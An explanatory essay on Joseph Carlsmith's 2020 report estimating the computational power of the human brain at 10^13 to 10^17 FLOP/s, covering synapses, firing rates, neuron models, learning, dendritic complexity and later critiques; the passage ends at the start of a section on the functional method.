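# Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of the brain's computational power

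## The question the report asks

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to perform mental tasks as well as a person does. Such estimates go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose own was published in 1958, after his death. In his main calculation, Carlsmith counts the signals that pass between brain cells and estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model them, which gives between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second.

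Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published the report in September 2020. It funded work on the risks of advanced AI, among other things, and wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do the things humans do, a question known as "AI timelines". Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some arguments for estimating an amount of computation from how the brain works. Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, started from these arguments, but the project soon expanded beyond them, and he warns readers not to assume that Amodei shares his conclusions.

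Carlsmith's academic background is in philosophy, and he disclaims expertise in neuroscience, computer science and physics. He therefore relied heavily on interviews with more than 30 experts. Open Philanthropy published notes on many of the conversations. *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, for instance, covers exchanges between autumn 2019 and spring 2020 with a researcher then at OpenAI. The notes are summaries that the experts approved, not transcripts.

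### Floating-point operations

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to an exponent. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is also the unit for a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. The V100, a graphics processor that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs around 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

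*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that brains do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any estimate of their computational power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) involves some translation. Carlsmith assumes only that enough FLOP/s could produce the same results as the brain, whatever mechanisms in the brain turn out to cause them, so his estimate does not require the brain to resemble a computer.

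Carlsmith chose FLOP/s partly for a practical reason. His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed a FLOP/s figure for the brain for her forecast of when people could afford to train powerful AI systems, a framework now known as biological anchors. The measure leaves out memory and bandwidth, and even a fast processor sits idle if it cannot store its data or fetch it in time. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, but not so much memory that a giant look-up table of answers could replace most of the arithmetic. Because of this assumption, readers cannot tell from his figures which actual machine would match a brain.

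Carlsmith also leaves out the difficulty of finding the software. In machine learning, this is done by training, which requires running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. A computer could therefore have enough FLOP/s to run a human-level system even if the computation and data needed to create that system were far out of reach.

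### Neurons and synapses

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in receiving and sending signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron has a main body, called the soma, branching extensions called dendrites that receive most of the incoming signals, and a long thin fibre called the axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep certain ions at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane, typically around −70 millivolts when the cell is at rest. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold of about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps in a pulse called an action potential, or spike.

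The spike travels down the axon to the tips of its branches. Each tip lies very close to another cell, usually to a dendrite of another neuron, and the junction is called a synapse. When the spike arrives, calcium enters the tip and can trigger the release of neurotransmitter, a chemical that diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the other side. The receptors open channels in the receiving neuron, which shifts its voltage, and the process starts again in that cell.

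Some synapses push the receiving neuron towards its threshold and others hold it back. Modellers often summarise the expected size and direction of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are among the main candidates for how the brain learns. Carlsmith uses the phrase "spike through synapse" for the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and "firing decision" for the process by which a neuron's inputs determine whether and when it spikes. Brains also have other ways of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and direct electrical contacts between cells, which may or may not add much to the computation a model needs.

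### Enough, the minimum, and "equivalent"

Carlsmith asks how much evidence the brain provides, for some number F, that a computer performing F FLOP/s could do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it, within an hour; reviewing a randomly chosen submission to the journal *Nature* within a week, about as well as the average referee; and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours.

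The number has to be big enough for each task taken separately, but not for a single system that can do everything any human has ever learned to do. Carlsmith calls a program that matches a typical brain's performance a "task-functional model". Only inputs and outputs count, so the question doesn't cover whether such a program would be conscious. He assumes without argument that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can in principle match the brain's performance.

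Carlsmith explains what sort of answer the question calls for with an analogy, which he repeats in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). A builder wants to put a brick bridge over a river that already has one bridge, and wonders how many bricks to buy. If the existing bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks, and if it is steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel. Either way, the builder might find that 100,000 bricks is enough. The minimum could be lower, but the builder doesn't know by how much, having studied one bridge and not the theoretical limits of bridge-building. Similarly, an estimate based on the brain can indicate how much computation is enough, but not the minimum needed. Christiano suspected that the gap between the two might be small for at least some tasks, those that use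 most of the brain's resources and that the brain does about as efficiently as anything could. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

Carlsmith thinks we can't calculate "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" until we say what we want to know, just as we couldn't calculate how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. An appendix to the report goes through what people might mean by this familiar phrase.

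People who ask how many FLOP/s it takes to match the brain might mean the bare minimum needed to do the tasks the brain does. The brain is only indirect evidence of that minimum. They might instead mean the minimum for a model that works the way the brain does, but then they have to say how similar the model must be. A program could divide its labour between two hemispheres, as the brain does, and do everything inside each one by the most efficient and least brain-like means available. That standard seems too loose, while simulating every molecule seems far too strict, and Carlsmith finds no principled way to choose a standard between these two. The same problem arises with computer chips. The MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, can run the video game Donkey Kong, but the FLOP/s needed to play the game the way a 6502 does depend on whether one copies the chip's transistors, its logic gates,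 or only its overall architecture. Copying a chip at the lowest level can also take far more computation than the chip itself performs. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of a V100 would need many more FLOP/s than the V100's own 10^14.

A forecaster might prefer to ask about the systems that people could actually find. Carlsmith's favourite version of this question is how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use. This is closer to the practical question, but answering it requires a theory of what engineering and training can discover, which neuroscience does not supply. Carlsmith also argues against simply counting the brain's operations, because the count depends on what an analyst treats as a basic operation. For example, ion channels open and close far more often than spikes reach synapses.

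Some later authors have accepted this point. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing power of civilisations in brains, uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain as a reference unit, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* takes 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith as the amount needed for brain-like competence achieved in a brain-like way. That description matches a narrower estimate in his appendix, for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse.

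### Earlier estimates

The best-known earlier figures come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used them to forecast when affordable hardware would catch up with the brain. Critics replied that hardware does nothing without software. Both men knew this and offered further arguments in response, but their case still relied heavily on when the hardware would catch up. Cotra's framework instead uses the brain figure as one input to an estimate of what training would cost.

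Moravec scaled up from the retina, while most others multiplied the number of synapses by a rate of activity. In 1989, Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses working at about 10 impulses a second and got 10^16 synaptic operations per second. In 1999, Kurzweil took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2×10^16 calculations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom used 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17. Carlsmith found that estimates of this kind run from about 10^12 to 10^17, in units that are not strictly comparable, and that they differ mainly because of different guesses about synapse numbers and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, because they would all be wrong if counting signals at synapses is the wrong approach.

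The most systematic predecessor is Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a brain into software. It has no single figure for the brain. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked out a separate cost for each level of detail at which an emulation might have to operate:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
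| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections between 10^8 populations | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of 10^15 small compartments of neurons | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 100 metabolites in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | States and locations of 1,000 proteins per compartment | 10^30 |
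| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 |

The method again multiplies the number of things to track by the FLOP needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For single molecules, that is 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15. Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs "quite debatable", and the arithmetic is loose in places. Carlsmith noticed that the entries for a spiking network multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 in the table. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants put the necessary level somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range of seven orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of such estimates, quotes the roadmap's figures for just that range. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30, which omits the single molecules.

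Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed for emulations, which have to be faithful to the brain at whatever level of detail one picks. Carlsmith requires only that a model perform tasks as well as the brain does, so it can leave out any detail it doesn't need for those tasks. He therefore needs to know how coarse a model can be before it starts to fail.

### Four methods and an unsettled science

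Carlsmith estimates the brain's computational power in four ways. The mechanistic method, to which he gives the most weight, estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already roughly do, and scales that system's FLOP/s up to the whole brain. The limit method looks for an upper bound, using the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts and the physical minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The communication method, which he treats only briefly, infers computing power from how fast the brain moves information between its parts.

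Carlsmith calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations, and neuroscience has no consensus to check them against. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better data alone might not solve the problem. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate anything they liked, and the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

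Because so little is settled, experts' views depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some of those Carlsmith interviewed began from simple neuron models that have had some success, and asked for strong reasons to add anything. Others began from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted proof before leaving anything out. Carlsmith observes that anyone who firmly believes in the brain's complexity and demands proof to the contrary is unlikely to get it. He did not try to interview a representative sample. People took part because they were willing to discuss the subject or because another interviewee had recommended them, and he thinks it plausible that this skewed the group towards those sympathetic to low figures. He also gave weight to experts' intuitions, and to some factual claims that he had not checked. This affects the result directly, because he cites the sympathy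 of various experts as part of his reason for finding 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

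## The calculation from synapses, spikes and neuron models

The mechanistic method requires a rule for deciding which parts of the brain's biology a model can leave out. Carlsmith's rule, which he first heard from Amodei, is to focus on the signals that pass between cells, because what happens inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only by changing the signals it sends. A model that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals as the real cell would therefore do the cell's job, even if it left out most of the chemistry inside. A set of such models, one for every cell that matters to performance, would be a task-functional model.

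Carlsmith divides the cost of running it into three parts:

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling

Standard neuron signalling consists of the transmission of spikes across synapses and firing decisions. Learning covers the changes experience makes to synapses and neurons. Carlsmith argues that the two together require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and that all other signalling adds little. He finds both claims plausible but neither clearly true.

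The rule about signals doesn't guarantee that a model will need little computation, because a cell could in principle do a great deal of computation to produce a simple signal. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took about 900 core-years, although the input and the output are both short. Neurons don't appear to be doing anything like that, but we have to look at each term in the calculation to see what they might be doing.

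### Counting spikes through synapses

The brain's 100 billion neurons have an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. The number is hard to measure, partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

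These firing rates are lower than many earlier authors assumed. Some neurons can reach or exceed Bostrom's 100 spikes a second, but the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use averages of 1 to 10. He went lower mainly because of an argument about energy that Peter Lennie made in 2003. After every spike, the cell uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane, so the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, limits how often its neurons can fire. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even when he chose values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body.

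Recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but they may over-represent active cells, because an electrode easily misses a neuron that rarely fires. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

Other people's inputs give similar counts. AI Impacts estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses, which gives about 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 spikes through synapses per second. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023; AGI is artificial general intelligence), thought Carlsmith was too cautious and narrowed the range to 10^13 to 10^14. An average rate of 10 spikes a second would raise the top of Carlsmith's range tenfold, but it would also mean that Lennie was wrong by a factor of at least ten.

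Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, got a much higher figure because they used the maximum firing rate instead of the average. They calculate that the time a neuron needs to recover after each spike limits it to 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. They count 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP for each spike a neuron sends, roughly one for each synapse that feeds into it. With 86 billion neurons, this makes 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. Their FLOP count per synapse matches the lowest that Carlsmith considers, so almost all of the difference comes from the firing rate. With 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, their formula would give about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Lennie's energy figures rule out a whole-brain average anywhere near their rate. Ma and Guo cite Lennie's paper, but only for the power the brain uses for computing and communication.

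Their headline figure of 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s comes from a separate calculation, based on how much information they think the brain can store. For that estimate, they assume neurons can distinguish moments one Planck time apart, about 5×10^-44 seconds, though they think neurons' actual resolution is far coarser.

### The cost of each spike

The simplest model treats a spike's arrival at a synapse as one addition, of the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. Artificial neural networks use two operations because they also multiply each input by its weight. But their inputs are more like firing rates, which a neuron needs several spikes to convey. A single spike either arrives or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. The arithmetic also needn't be very precise. Estimates of how finely synapses and voltages vary range from a fraction of a bit to about 7 bits,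 and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter only some of the time, with a probability below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. Christiano thought that a program could imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in a more complicated way. The effect of a spike also builds up and fades over time, as channels in the receiving cell open and close. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-like electronics, allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this in 2010. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought that a model could summarise the effect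 fairly easily or leave it out. Carlsmith still sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything he has missed.

If each spike through a synapse requires 1 to 100 FLOP, then 10^13 to 10^15 of them per second require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of this range has little direct support, since more than half of the 100 FLOP is margin. Sarpeshkar's total was 6×10^16 FLOP/s, which he meant as a lower bound. He assumed 2.4×10^14 synapses, an average of 5 spikes a second, and roughly 50 FLOP per spike through a synapse, including some for learning. With Carlsmith's lower firing rates, the same calculation would give between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

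### Charging for time instead of spikes

These estimates depend on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With time-steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Even at 1 FLOP per update, the total would start at the top of Carlsmith's range, and shorter time-steps or more complicated updates would push it higher. Sandberg and Bostrom counted this way, which is the main reason their figure for a spiking network is so much larger than his.

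Carlsmith answers that in a simple model nothing changes at a synapse between spikes, so the extra updates would only add zeros. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues used this in their 2009 simulation of a cortex, updating neurons at every time-step but synapses only when spikes arrived. The same method works for a quantity that only fades between spikes, because the program can calculate how far it has faded when the next spike arrives. The answer fails if a synapse contains several quantities that keep affecting one another between spikes, since a program might then have to update them at every time-step. Such quantities are most likely to matter for learning.

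A commenter on Byrnes's post raised the practical objection that graphics processors reach their top speeds only when multiplying dense matrices, while spikes are sparse. Carlsmith regards wasted operations of this kind as an engineering problem, not as a sign that the brain's tasks require more arithmetic.

### Firing decisions

Neurons are 1,000 to 10,000 times less numerous than synapses, so one might expect firing decisions to cost almost nothing by comparison. But a neuron could fire at any moment, and the usual models check whether it does at every time-step. A thousand or more checks a second, against an average of one spike or less, roughly make up for the smaller number of neurons. The cost then depends on the choice of neuron model:

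| Model | What it computes | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | Passes on the summed input if it is positive, and otherwise gives zero | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | Two equations that reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons | 13 FLOP per 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Equations for the flow of different ions through the membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

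The ReLU is a standard component of artificial neural networks. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed their model in the 1950s, and the version in the table treats the whole neuron as a single compartment with one voltage. Carlsmith took the compute estimates for the two biological models from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich and didn't check them. He uses the ReLU for the low end of his range and Hodgkin-Huxley for the high end, and regards the Izhikevich model as a decent default.

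Carlsmith thinks that running a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron would be more than enough. Simpler models predict spikes fairly well. In a 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner, these models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. Izhikevich argued that his two equations differ from a class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. Artificial neural networks perform difficult tasks with very simple units, and programmers can often swap one simple function for another without much effect. Christiano found it hard to describe any computation for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would be a more useful building block than something simpler. Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial fraction of the computational neuroscientists who have a view, and perhaps a majority, would agree with him.

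The prediction results are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers got many of them from neurons in a dish, often by injecting current straight into the soma, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. Dendrites can combine nearby inputs in ways that a simple sum would miss. Amodei suggested a reason why modelling this shouldn't add much computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs (1,000 FLOP) and applies one nonlinear function to the sum (10 FLOP) uses 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 of those inputs and apply their own function before the soma combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs, so with these figures the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

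However, this comparison starts from a model that processes every input at every time-step, whereas Carlsmith counts computation for inputs only when spikes arrive. He concedes that evaluating 100 or 1,000 dendritic functions per neuron at every time-step could easily multiply his estimate by 100 or 1,000. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require, and deep-network models of single neurons provide the main evidence that the amount could be far higher.

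The length and number of the time-steps are also uncertain. In some conditions, even simulations of very simple neurons need steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how a large network synchronises. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith has built networks that recognise numbers and predict sequences of them, typically with steps of one millisecond. Christiano thought that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar appears to have counted the computation for a millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model only when a neuron fires. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, this would reduce the model's estimate from 10^17 to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s.

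### Learning

The estimate also has to cover learning, since the brain picks up new tasks as well as performing familiar ones. Slow changes should take little computation. Adults seem to grow hundreds of new neurons a day at most. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared and disappeared over two weeks. Compared with 10^14 events a second, changes this rare would add very little even if each one took a huge number of FLOP. Changes in synaptic weights are harder to dismiss, because some of them depend on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds.

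Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain changes its weights. Hebbian rules adjust each weight according to the activity of the two neurons it links, and sometimes a reward signal as well. Each update might take 3 to 5 FLOP. Artificial networks mostly learn by gradient descent, in which a program works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to an error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, so learning roughly doubles the total. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse with several variables that interact on different timescales, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones too easily. Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that this would take 2 to 30 times as many FLOP as a model with one variable per synapse.

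Carlsmith also considers energy use. By Lennie's figures, standard neuron signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the estimate. But a process that uses very little energy can still take a great many FLOP to model in detail, so this argument is only suggestive.

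Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for learning, which is somewhat more than the Hebbian, gradient-based and Benna-Fusi figures, but he thinks learning might need less than 1. He relied mostly on experts' comments for these estimates and counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

Byrnes guesses about 1 FLOP per synapse per second, while davidad (David Dalrymple), a researcher whom Carlsmith had interviewed, guesses about 1,000. With 10^14 synapses, these figures give totals of 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Davidad pictures about ten quantities in each small compartment of a neuron, all affecting one another and changing about 100 times a second. People usually leave such chemistry out because it is too slow to influence what the brain does in the next moment, but davidad points out that this is no reason to leave it out when modeling learning. He says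 his figure would be a lot lower if it didn't have to cover learning and memory. Byrnes's post asks only how much computation it would take to run a human-level AI, not to train one, so the gap would narrow if both estimated the computation needed to run a brain that had already learned.

Davidad in effect counts computation per second rather than per spike. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Carlsmith's upper estimate for learning comes to 10 to 100 FLOP per synapse per second, well below davidad's 1,000. Davidad's total stays within Carlsmith's range only because he assumes 10^14 synapses. With 10^15, it would be 10^18 FLOP/s. His ten quantities are a guess, but it is hard to show he is wrong because experimenters struggle to observe the molecular machinery at synapses.

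### Other signals

Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that diffuse through the space between cells and act on whole groups of them. These chemical signals clearly affect brain function, but they are slow and infrequent. A neuron may need to fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of neuropeptide. Carlsmith reasons that signals that travel slowly and reach many cells at once allow less complex computation than fast signals aimed at one cell. He treats this as a rule of thumb, since a slow process could still involve many interacting parts.

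Glia, the brain's main non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, though scientists long believed there were ten times as many. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would probably less than double the total, and one study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. But this cell-by-cell comparison may be misleading. A single human astrocyte, a star-shaped type of glial cell, may influence about two million synapses. In zebrafish, astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working, and then cause it to change its behaviour.

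Carlsmith's case is weakest for gap junctions, the channels that join some neurons directly. They pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, and Eliasmith suggested modelling them as connections that update at every time-step. With millisecond time-steps and about one spike a second at an ordinary synapse, gap junctions would dominate the computation unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than synapses. They are thought to be much rarer, but Carlsmith doesn't establish that they are rare enough. He sets them aside mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat their role as minor.

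This is weak support. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still lists gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that regulate groups of neurons) among the features whose functional importance scientists poorly understand, and adds that most models leave out neuromodulation. We can't infer how much computation a mechanism would require from the fact that modellers leave it out.

### The total

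Carlsmith estimates that synaptic transmission and firing decisions each take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning has the same upper limit but a lower limit somewhere below 10^13. He adds nothing for other signalling. The sum would be about 3×10^13 to 3×10^17, but he considers this precision misleading and gives the overall range as 10^13 to 10^17.

Carlsmith's ranges for the components are similar because he didn't derive them independently, as he admits in a note. He started from 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse and observed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover various other models and complications. The agreement between the components is therefore not extra evidence for the total. If he was wrong to count FLOPs per spike, the error affects his estimates for both synaptic transmission and learning.

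## Evidence for higher and lower figures, and the three other methods

Carlsmith's upper figure for firing decisions, 10^17 FLOP/s, is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, but that model ignores dendrites. In a 2019 preprint, revised in 2020 and later published in *Neuron*, David Beniaguev and colleagues examined how much computation a model with dendrites needs. Scaled up to the whole brain, their result suggests a figure about 20,000 times higher than Carlsmith's.

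### One neuron as a deep network

Beniaguev's team trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed biophysical simulation of a pyramidal cell in layer 5 of the cortex. They gave the simulated cell random synaptic inputs and trained the networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire and the voltage in its soma. The successful network had seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its spike predictions scored 0.9911, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

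Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the voltage around them is already raised and have long-lasting effects. The effect of one input therefore depends on other recent inputs. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated the network's computation from its design. Every millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over a window of 35 milliseconds in each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. Together, the other six layers take 3.4 million of each. The total is about 20 million FLOP per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The network is still about 2,000 times faster than the original simulation. Viktor Oláh and colleagues also used neural networks to speed up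 simulations of realistic neurons, work that Davison and Appukuttan discuss in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (2022).

Carlsmith calls the result an interesting piece of evidence for very high figures but doesn't give it much weight. It came from a single new study, and Beniaguev's team thought that a smaller network might be enough. The study also required very precise predictions of both voltage and spikes, which the brain's tasks may not require. And a system that takes a lot of computation to predict isn't necessarily good at computing. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one. Beniaguev's team proposed a test that would avoid this last objection: teaching a real layer 5 neuron to do something such a network can do, such as classify handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

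Amodei's argument that the branching of dendrites limits the computation needed to model them is also relevant to the seven-layer network. His limit holds only if each branch receives its own share of the inputs. In the network, every channel receives the outputs of all the channels below it, and a dendritic tree has no room for that many connections. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model shaped more like a dendrite could need less computation. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by this kind of argument.

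How complex a model of a neuron must be depends partly on what it has to predict. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Bartlett Mel and a colleague found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that earlier studies of this kind predicted firing rates averaged over time, whereas Beniaguev's team predicted individual spikes. The same review describes experiments in which calcium channels let dendrites compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together, which no single layer of simple summing units can do. So dendrites do more than sum their inputs, but two layers may be enough if the brain mostly uses firing rates. Carlsmith guesses that rates are sufficient in many contexts, though not all.

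Later work also gives reasons to lower the figure of 2×10^21. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Beniaguev's networks performed almost as well with four layers as with seven. Using four layers reduces the computation by only about a fifth, because most of it is in the first layer. Counting operations only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith does at synapses, reduces it more. In any given millisecond most synapses receive no spike, so most of the first layer's multiplications are by zero. A program that skipped them would need about 7×10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain with seven layers, and 3×10^20 with four.

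*Parallel functional architectures* also presents its own network, which has four layers of only 40 units. It has 31 million parameters, against 9.2 million in the seven-layer network, mainly because it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds. Nearly all the parameters are in the first layer, where each spike would trigger about 14,000 additions. The later layers need about 10,000 FLOP per step. At one spike per synapse per second, the whole network needs roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^19 for the brain. The comparison with the seven-layer network is rough, because the neuron in this case had 2,200 inputs instead of 1,278.

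Researchers have also tried to design models that need less computation from the start. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a phenomenological model, which describes how a neuron behaves without simulating the underlying mechanisms. If a model of this kind could match the cell with 10,000 parameters, and used each once per millisecond, the whole brain would need 2×10^18 FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of the original figure of 2×10^21 but still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Dendrites are therefore still a serious reason to think the range is too low, though a much weaker one than the original figure implies.

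### Reasons for lower figures

Modelling every neuron separately may be unnecessary. Recordings show that neurons in a local network tend to vary together. One 2017 study found that about ten variables could describe most of the activity in networks of thousands of neurons. Some of this redundancy may exist because neurons are noisy and the brain has to average over many of them to get a reliable signal. Digital computers don't have this problem. If a program could track the shared variables and ignore the individual cells, it might need far less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not work out how much less, and says this is the first thing he would investigate with more time.

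Neural circuits can also tolerate large differences in their parts. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, noted that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models cannot reproduce.

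Carlsmith tests the mechanistic method on a machine whose capacity we know. A V100 chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2×10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Similarly, one transistor-level simulation of the 6502 microprocessor ran at about 1 kilohertz on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz, so the computer ticked about a million times for each tick of the simulated chip.

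Counting spikes through synapses might be a similar mistake, but nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or more like an arithmetic unit. The estimate could also be too low if a model at the level of synapses left out something the brain needs.

Leaving out whole brain regions would reduce the estimate less. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments. But it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, and some tasks a model has to perform, such as neurosurgery, probably depend on it. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it. He also admits that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

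### The functional method

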